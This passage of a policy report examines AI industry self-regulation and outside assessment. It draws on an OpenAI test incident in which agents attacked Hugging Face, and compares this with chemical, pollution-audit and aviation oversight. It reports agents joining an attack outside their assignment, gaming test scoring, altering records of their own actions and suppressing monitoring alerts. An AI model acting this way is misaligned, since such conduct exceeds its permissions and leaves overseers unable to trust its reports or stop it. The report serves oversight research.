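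The safety committee's role in this is unclear. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) in July that the committee was overseeing the company's review. OpenAI's August summary does not mention the committee, and the public record does not show whether its members knew about the earlier warnings. The committee's formal authority covers the development of models as well as their deployment, but its known interventions concern releases, and it may not review a model that OpenAI never plans to release.

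OpenAI did accept burdensome limits afterwards. It paused some training, required monitoring of many more tests and wrote clearer rules about who can stop a run or approve restarting it. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The run restarted two days later, according to Not For Private Gain.

### What METR could examine

OpenAI invited METR, the nonprofit that also reviews Anthropic's risk reports, to investigate. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

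Hugging Face believed the agents were looking for answers to the test, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how it was scored. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and were trying to make failure look like success. Some joined the attack after recognising that it was outside their assignment, and some altered the records of their own actions. METR found small alterations of this kind in about 7% of the records it evaluated. Any company that tests its own models may therefore be relying on evidence that the models can change.

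METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the dates METR could examine and could redact non-public information from its report. METR stated that, apart from redactions it described, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The investigators had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They also acknowledged that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

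The most serious limitation of METR's investigation was its scope, which did not include the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation and plans to prevent another attack. It therefore gave a much better explanation of what the agents did than of why nobody stopped them, and it did not assess the safety committee. In November, OpenAI agreed to give METR and three other organisations continuing access as embedded assessors.

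### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, the California attorney general who had negotiated the 2025 memorandum, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards. No court has ruled on these allegations.

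According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. If so, the state's investigation obtained information that OpenAI's voluntary reporting had left out. The number alone does not show how serious the undisclosed incidents were or whether OpenAI had a duty to publish them.

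The two sides also differ on how OpenAI discovered the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it. In its August account, OpenAI wrote that it discovered the attack through its own security alert and then notified Hugging Face.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. Other developers' models have also broken into outside systems during tests, but that doesn't show that OpenAI took adequate precautions. The spokesperson also pointed to the detailed reports the company had published. Bonta uses some of OpenAI's disclosures against it, including its October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts.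 Companies may conclude that candour is legally risky, although concealing incidents could get them sued for deception.

Bonta sued under California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, so he did not need to prove that OpenAI had broken the memorandum. He also named the foundation, which houses the safety committee, as a defendant, so it must answer for the incident alongside the company.

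The state wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the unfair competition law. If a court counted 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, though it could count violations in other ways. A court order would probably matter more to a company of OpenAI's size, because OpenAI can waive its own rules but could not waive the order. The state could also seek the safety committee's records, which might establish whether anyone told its members about the messages in May.

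## What chemical plants, pollution audits and aircraft show about self-certification

Nobody can yet measure whether the safety rules that Anthropic and OpenAI write for themselves make their models less dangerous, because few companies train such models and there is no similar group without rules for comparison. Older industries have regulated themselves for much longer, and researchers have sometimes been able to compare a company's promises with the pollution it released.

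### A chemical industry programme without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade group, responded with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

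Responsible Care listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for emissions. A member had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could count a drive to use less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to check it. One of the trade association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

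*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 paper by the business school researchers King and Lenox, examined whether members of the chemical industry's self-regulation program cut their toxic emissions faster than other chemical companies. They used a federal database of the toxic releases that manufacturers must report, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because a pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with those expected from a facility of its size in the same branch of the industry.

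Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than their peers, and they did not catch up. After the programme began, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about two. King and Lenox also measured each company's improvement relative to the rest of its branch of the industry. Members again improved more slowly, but the gap was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for lasting differences between companies. That test relied on the few companies that joined or left, as membership grew only from 130 to 160 in six years. The evidence that Responsible Care slowed its members' improvement is therefore fairly weak, but none of the main tests showed members improving faster than non-members.

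Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. The association could have published an accurate chart of its members' falling emissions. Only the comparison with non-members suggests that the programme did not cause the fall. An AI company whose models misbehave less each year has the same difficulty proving that its safety policy is the reason.

The study has other weaknesses. Companies chose whether to join and reported their own emissions, so members may have looked dirtier because they reported more carefully. Responsible Care may also have led non-members to improve, either by drawing campaigners' attention to them or through members' advice to their suppliers. Comparing the two groups would then miss part of the benefit.

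King and Lenox think the programme let poor performers hide behind their membership, because outsiders could see that a company belonged even if they could not measure its emissions. They also point out that the industry was protecting its reputation. A polluter suffers mainly if people find out, unlike fishermen, who soon catch less if they overfish their own waters, so a trade association can try to change public opinion instead of reducing pollution.

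Economists who studied similar plants between 1988 and 2001 reached a harsher estimate, that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to the others. But there is some evidence that members had fewer accidents in those years. The two findings are compatible, because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while the neighbours breathe most of the emissions. Self-regulation may work better for dangers that would cost the company a lot of money.

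By 2002 the industry was answering its critics by pointing to a new management system and a security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 members also had to obtain outside certification. According to King in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, a federal report credited the research with directly helping to improve the programme.

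The certificates do not seem to have reduced emissions or accidents much. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically significant effect on emissions on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Both studies could have missed a small benefit. It isn't surprising that a benefit is hard to find, since the companies hired the certifiers, who mostly examined management systems rather than measuring what plants released.

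### Promises under inspection

American environmental regulators have inspectors and can impose penalties, whereas Responsible Care had no penalties and, at first, no inspectors. Since 1995, the federal Environmental Protection Agency has reduced or waived penalties for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly and fix them. Companies that use this policy are in effect promising to police themselves.

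Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to find out when promises to self-regulate led to better compliance. Facilities were more likely to keep their promises when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through.

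This is the best evidence in favour of self-regulation under supervision. It suggests that a promise can have some value, and that inspection and self-regulation work better together. An inspector may visit a plant only one day a year, so it helps if the company looks for its own leaks on the other days. Inspecting competitors matters too, because a manager who knows that inspectors also visit rival plants has less reason to fear that honest compliance will put her company at a disadvantage. Anthropic had roughly that fear when it gave up its promise to hold back unsafe models.

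The result on threats is more surprising, since a company facing sanctions would seem to have more reason to behave. Short and Toffel attribute it to motivation, because the tools regulators use can encourage or undermine a company's sense of obligation. A simpler explanation is that threats bring in companies that would otherwise have promised nothing, many of which never intended to change. If threats weaken sincere companies' motivation, regulators should make fewer of them, but if threats only add insincere promises, they do little harm.

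Either way, an outsider has reason to trust a promise less if the company made it to escape a threat. This also complicates Teubner's view that institutions change under intense pressure, because steady surveillance seems to have helped companies keep their promises, while they were less likely to keep promises made under direct threat. Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, which keeps heavier sanctions in reserve, fits this evidence fairly well.

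Regulators chose which facilities to watch closely, and facilities chose whether to promise, so some other difference between the facilities could explain part of Short and Toffel's result. The finding about poor compliers is discouraging because they have the most room to improve. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement backed by penalties.

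### Auditors who depend on the polluter

Governments often lack enough inspectors, so they require companies to hire private auditors instead. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can pick a lenient one, as employers can under New York's law on hiring tools. An auditor who wants more work has a reason to become known for leniency.

Gujarat, one of India's most industrial states, has required audits of its more polluting plants since 1996. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's water and air, and reports to the state regulator. Under the rules, auditors who file false reports can lose their certification, and an audit firm can audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. But plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about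 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the regulator, that tested a different arrangement. The researchers randomly chose about half of the 473 plants that qualified for these audits in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. They assigned each chosen plant an auditor at random. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a fifth of the readings, and in the second year the more accurate auditors earned more. The remaining plants chose and hired their own auditors as before.

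The researchers also rechecked some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of plants under that system exceeded the limit on particles from boiler chimneys, but the rechecks found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% of the rechecks. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

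The reform cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more pollution under the new one, so the drop was not simply the result of recruiting more honest auditors.

One can estimate from these figures how often a report of compliance was correct, assuming that the rechecks were accurate and that auditors never reported a compliant reading as over the limit. Under the old system, about 56% of readings met the limit, but auditors reported about 85% as meeting it. A report of compliance was therefore correct about 66% of the time, not much better than the 56% expected from picking a reading at random. Under the reform, it was correct about 92% of the time.

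Plants also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly through cleaner water. But the share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which was not statistically significant, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all of the cuts. The regulator's penalties explain this well, since honest reports changed what plants did mainly where a severe penalty was likely. The regulator warned of closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit.

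A parallel experiment by the same researchers supports this interpretation. They doubled the inspection rate at some plants and assigned the extra visits at random, but compliance increased only slightly. The regulator's inspectors were already good at finding the extreme polluters, which were the plants the regulator punished.

The audit trial's main weakness is that the researchers introduced the reforms together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution did jump when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. Random assignment without a fixed fee would have let auditors skip measurements to save money, and a higher fee without rechecks would have let them keep the extra money and report as before. The trial also lasted only two years, and in a longer one the people doing the rechecks might start to collude with auditors. A few very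 dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the fall in pollution, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the estimated fall to 0.11 standard deviations.

About three in ten plants filed no audit report in a given year, with or without the reform, so better auditors could not help the regulator assess those plants.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. In every other audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly, so the trial is unusually valuable, but the evidence for this kind of reform comes largely from one place.

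### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves new aircraft in the United States, delegates much of the work to the companies that build them. It has used manufacturers' engineers for decades. Under an older system, the FAA appointed these engineers individually and they reported to the agency. From 2009, Boeing ran a unit that did this work as an organisation. Boeing selected, paid and managed the unit's members, although they signed approvals on the FAA's behalf.

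Boeing used this unit for the 737 MAX, which the FAA certified on 8 March 2017. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), the MAX was the twelfth derivative of the 737, a design from the 1960s. When the FAA certifies a derivative, it concentrates on what has changed, so a manufacturer has a reason to describe changes as small. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA initially delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing's unit, and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016.

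The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected how it handled. Boeing compensated with MCAS, software that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS could originally move the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees and extended the software to low speeds, but important FAA officials did not learn how much more powerful it had become. MCAS also relied on a single sensor at a time. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight less than five months later. The crashes killed 189 and 157 people, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

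After an 18-month investigation, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, its management's lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, but other inquiries found similar problems. In 2019, a panel of international aviation authorities concluded that the FAA was not adequately aware of what MCAS did.

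Boeing had some of the information that the FAA lacked. The company assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this test, but investigators found no evidence that anyone told the agency.

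Boeing also had commercial reasons to keep attention away from MCAS. It wanted airlines to be able to move pilots to the MAX without expensive simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required that training. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the responding employees who acted for the FAA said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

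These findings fit a conflict of interest better than Luhmann's theory, because people at Boeing had noticed the danger and described it plainly. The four-second assumption may be an exception. It was an accepted industry convention, and engineers who used it in good faith could have approved the design without asking how real pilots would behave with several alarms sounding at once.

Delegation explains only part of what went wrong. After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix the software. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. It had the evidence and the legal power to act, and Boeing could not have overruled it.

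The best argument for keeping delegation is that no regulator could do all the work. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told the Senate in March 2019 that taking the work back would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The people who best understand a new flight-control system are also usually those designing it. In the decade before the crashes, US airlines had very few passenger deaths in aircraft that manufacturers had helped to certify. The MAX is a single case with no comparison group, so it cannot show that delegation makes flying more dangerous on average.

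But this argument supports delegating some work without settling who should choose the delegates or which judgements the regulator should keep. Congress addressed both questions in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual members of a manufacturer's unit and give them advisers from its own staff. It cannot delegate decisions about certain critical new design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems like MCAS, and supervisors who interfere with the unit's work can face fines.

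The reforms concern design, but a well-designed aircraft can still be assembled incorrectly. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it. The FAA itself had been approving each finished MAX since 2019, but its approval did not guarantee that anyone had looked behind the panel. In September 2025 the agency allowed Boeing to resume issuing some of these approvals, with Boeing and the FAA alternating weeks.

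### What carries over to AI

Two competent laboratories that sample the same pipe should get roughly the same result, and a legal limit determines whether it is too high. Some properties of AI systems can be checked in a similar way. An auditor can count how often a hiring tool selects men and women, count the words a court's transcription program gets wrong, or check whether a system keeps the logs the law requires.

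Gujarat's reform would suit these cases well. A city could charge employers a fee, use it to pay randomly assigned auditors, and have someone else recheck a fifth of the results. Employers could no longer choose a lenient auditor or withhold an audit whose result they disliked. The law would still need to define clearly which tools it covers.

The reform would help much less in checking whether a model has hidden goals, because researchers have no agreed unit for measuring them and no limit to compare a measurement with. Measuring pollution again catches an auditor who invents readings, but running the same safety test again repeats any mistake in its design. Anthropic and METR both rated the risk from Anthropic's models as low but disagreed about whether the company's methods would have detected a higher risk, and repeating the tests could not settle that disagreement.

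Another problem is that tests can miss rare failures. If a tester runs a model 3,000 times and sees no dangerous behaviour, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a model that performs a million tasks a day would behave dangerously about 1,000 times a day. A factory's pollution may vary, but a few dozen samples will usually reveal whether it regularly exceeds a limit.

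Plants in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters just for that day, so unannounced rechecks helped. An AI developer can inspect its staff without warning, but the model may still detect a test from its contents. Monitoring a model in real use is closer to an unannounced visit, though it can find a danger only after deployment.

Random assignment also needs enough auditors and clients. Forty-two audit firms took part in the Gujarat trial's first year, while only a handful of organisations can evaluate the most capable AI models. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer periods where they need a long time to learn a client's business, as they probably would with AI developers.

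The American chemical studies were possible because a law made members and non-members report the same releases in the same format. King and Lenox warned that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no comparable record. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but nobody can say whether that number is high, because other developers do not have to count such events the same way. A common definition and a duty to report would at least let researchers compare companies that adopt a voluntary code with those that do not.

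Boeing's position is closer to an advanced AI developer's, because both know far more than their regulators and can change a system after the regulator has examined it. A duty to report such changes would make sense for AI too. But after a plane crashes, investigators can recover its flight recorders, and two crashes in less than five months led regulators around the world to ground the MAX. There may be no single event to investigate if a model gives thousands of people slightly worse medical advice, or if a court's software leaves evidence out of its summaries.

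## Outside assessors and regulators of AI companies

Most outsiders who examine advanced AI models see a developer's internal evidence only if the developer allows it. They also have no power comparable to that of the aviation regulators who grounded the 737 MAX without needing Boeing's consent. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators continuing "employee-like access". He compared them to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would give outside evaluators the same access.

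Until recently, evaluators usually tested a nearly finished model shortly before its release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such tests could not have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. Testing a finished model cannot reveal whether the company's monitors cover every internal use, or what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm.

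### Anthropic's terms for METR

On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessment team, along with company computers and office space. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish all its safety evidence, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants outsiders to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

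Akinai (2026), in the Japanese outlet *Nihon Jiji Shimbun*, describes the terms in more detail. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and details of its models' architecture. It considers architectural details seldom relevant to risk and thinks a leak of them through evaluators who also work with rivals would be especially damaging, but staff can approve exceptions. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk.

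Anthropic cannot block METR's reports. It can require METR to remove information in agreed categories, such as confidential intellectual property, and it has the final say on what belongs in a category. METR is allowed to say publicly what access it had and whether it thinks a removal was justified. If METR objected publicly, readers would know that it disputed a removal, but not what was removed.

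It is too early to tell how narrow the categories are in practice. For its November review of Anthropic's automated research, METR agreed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. METR had started the underlying study before the October announcement, so this broader right to redact may be left over from earlier terms.

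Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, reviewed the chemical and biological section of the February risk report. According to Akinai, SecureBio received the unredacted report and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 further questions over two months. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic's ratings, but Anthropic could have vetoed the review. A favourable review is weaker evidence when the company could have suppressed an unfavourable one, although Anthropic let METR publish a critical review under similar terms.

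Anthropic thinks independent evaluators should own no shares in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Donations fund the evaluator METR, which also accepts free access and computing credits from AI companies. In the long run, Anthropic wants a government or a pooled fund to pay evaluators. Neither source of funding exists yet, so Anthropic directly pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models. This makes Accenture a contractor rather than an external check, though its work may be excellent. METR is closer to an external check, but Anthropic still chose METR, and no law obliges Anthropic to renew the arrangement.

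### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its own programme in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each with a different task and different terms.

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit research lab Transluce says its staff will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and other misaligned behaviour. They can read models' raw reasoning and a large number of transcripts. OpenAI must approve each staff member, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI supplies computing power and equipment. Transluce will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

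Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, because most of the activity in the July attack came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. If Transluce found a similar danger in such a model, it could not tell the public, though it could tell OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the unredacted report. The committee at least gains a source of information other than the executives it oversees.

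Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. The team will examine whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that her team switched off a monitor for a week because it slowed a training run. If no log shows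 this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems right. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

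OpenAI can ask assessors to make redactions and delay publication. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilots as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman promised. Transluce agrees that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. The pilots are an improvement on testing a finished model, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. But neither AI company has given its assessors the power to stop a release, and both can end the arrangements by not renewing them.

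### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies mainly on documents that developers produce. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new model, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. A stricter bill, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

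The public framework gives outsiders something to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. OpenAI had written the disputed wording itself and could change it. California can fine developers under SB 53, but it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under more general laws.

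New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has no enforcement record. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The office will receive developers' documents, but the Act does not require an outsider to test their models.

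Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent outsiders of their choosing evaluate their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

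On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, order a company to withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On paper, this is the strongest external check on frontier developers, because the Commission can choose who evaluates a model and impose the consequences. It has held these powers for only four months, which is too short to judge how it will use them.

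### Government access before release

A June 2026 US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

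The title of Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, from April, suggests that critics doubted federal testing even before the order. The newer dispute concerns the administration's refusal, reported by The Information in early November, to release information on the framework. Without that information, outsiders can't tell what officials test, what result would make them object, or whether they treat rival companies alike.

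Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published test for bioweapons knowledge could guide an attacker. But the government could list the models it has examined, describe its criteria in general terms and report how many objections it has raised without helping anyone build a weapon.

| Arrangement | What outsiders examine | Who chooses and pays them | Who controls publication | Possible consequence |
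|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, training, safeguards and internal records | Anthropic chooses; METR relies on donations | METR, subject to redactions in agreed categories | Public criticism |
| OpenAI's pilots | Selected models, tests and records | OpenAI chooses; it does not pay Transluce | Assessors, subject to redactions and other limits | Public criticism; reports to OpenAI's safety committee |
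| SB 53 | Company documents and incident reports | State officials | Company, for its framework and model reports | Fines up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Company documents and incident reports | State officials | Company, for its framework | Fines up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU rules and Code | Documents; models too, under the Code or if the Commission decides | Developer under the Code; Commission for its own evaluations | Developer and Commission | Fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal |
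| US framework | Models before release | Federal government | Federal government | None under the order; export controls have forced a withdrawal |

The outsiders with the most access to AI companies therefore have the least power over them. METR can read Anthropic's internal discussions but can only criticise what it finds, while California can impose fines but relies largely on what companies send it. One obvious improvement would be to link assessors with regulators, for example by requiring assessors to report serious findings to a regulator.

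### A proposal for independent audits

The most developed plan for going further is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026), led by Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. Under this plan, third parties would use secure access to non-public information to verify developers' claims about safety and security and to assess their practices against standards. The paper's main contribution is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which indicates how much confidence an audit can justify.

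A first-level audit gives limited assurance. It lasts a few weeks and concentrates on one system, which auditors test through its API with a small amount of internal information. A second-level audit takes months and covers the company as well as its models. Auditors interview staff from several departments, test models with the safeguards removed, and read training logs and records of computing power allocation, governance decisions and earlier incidents. The highest level involves continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

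The scale helps show what existing checks lack. For example, METR's August investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not cover earlier incidents or OpenAI's response to them. A second-level audit would have covered both, with a better chance of explaining why nobody stopped the agents.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies shared their most capable internal models and information about how they monitored those models. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for a release, which suits companies that use their best models internally for months. However, the participating companies decided what non-public information METR could disclose.

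Better access does not make auditors independent if the developer still hires them. A safer design would adapt the Gujarat reform by charging each developer a fee, letting a public body assign the auditor, and preventing the developer from ending the contract early. Money should not be a major obstacle. Forty auditors at $500,000 each per year would cost $20 million a year. Akinai reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to put at least $1 billion into evaluation and related work over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year each.

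### Expertise, secrets and security

Few people can do this work. A single organization, METR, has both a team at Anthropic and two assessments planned at OpenAI. If a law suddenly required second-level audits of every developer, many of the audits would probably be poor. That is a reason to phase them in, starting with the companies whose models are most dangerous. Auditors also don't need expertise in every area. SecureBio can assess biological risks without being able to judge whether a model is hiding its goals, and an ordinary security firm can check who has permission to switch off a monitor.

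Companies also worry about trade secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Such measures reduce the risk of leaks but can't eliminate it, so it is sensible for Anthropic to withhold its model architecture when an assessment doesn't require it.

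Evaluators, like developers, have secrets to protect, because a developer that knows the questions in a safety test could train its model to pass. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing approaches neglect the evaluator's need for privacy, and explores cryptography and special hardware as solutions. Ideally, an evaluator could run a private test on a private model without either side learning more than the result.

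None of this explains why a company should have the last word on what counts as secret. OpenAI lets Transluce take disputes about redactions to executives and then to the safety committee, and Anthropic decides for itself which information fits its categories. A retired judge with a security clearance and a technical adviser could settle such disputes in a few days. The company would keep its secrets, and readers would have more reason to believe it had redacted nothing else.

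Security is a more serious problem, because every additional organisation with access is another target. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March, attackers stole a key to its account for public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses. OpenAI (2026) reported that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests at two outside partners.

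Having assessors work in the developer's offices on its computers avoids some of this danger, because the model never leaves. This does not protect against a careless or dishonest assessor, but the developer's own employees pose the same risk, and there are more of them. OpenAI's own tests led to a worse escape than either of the two it reported at its partners. The best response is to hold assessors to at least the same security standards as the staff they work beside.

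### Delay and competition law

A compulsory examination is meant to delay a model if the examiner finds a serious fault, but it could also hold up a useful model or give a less careful competitor time to catch up. The length of the delay depends largely on when the examination starts. If the government examines the model during the same 30 days in which the company runs its final tests, it adds little delay. Embedded assessors can start during training and may know the model well by the time it is ready. A law could also prevent indefinite delay by letting the release go ahead if the examiner misses a deadline.

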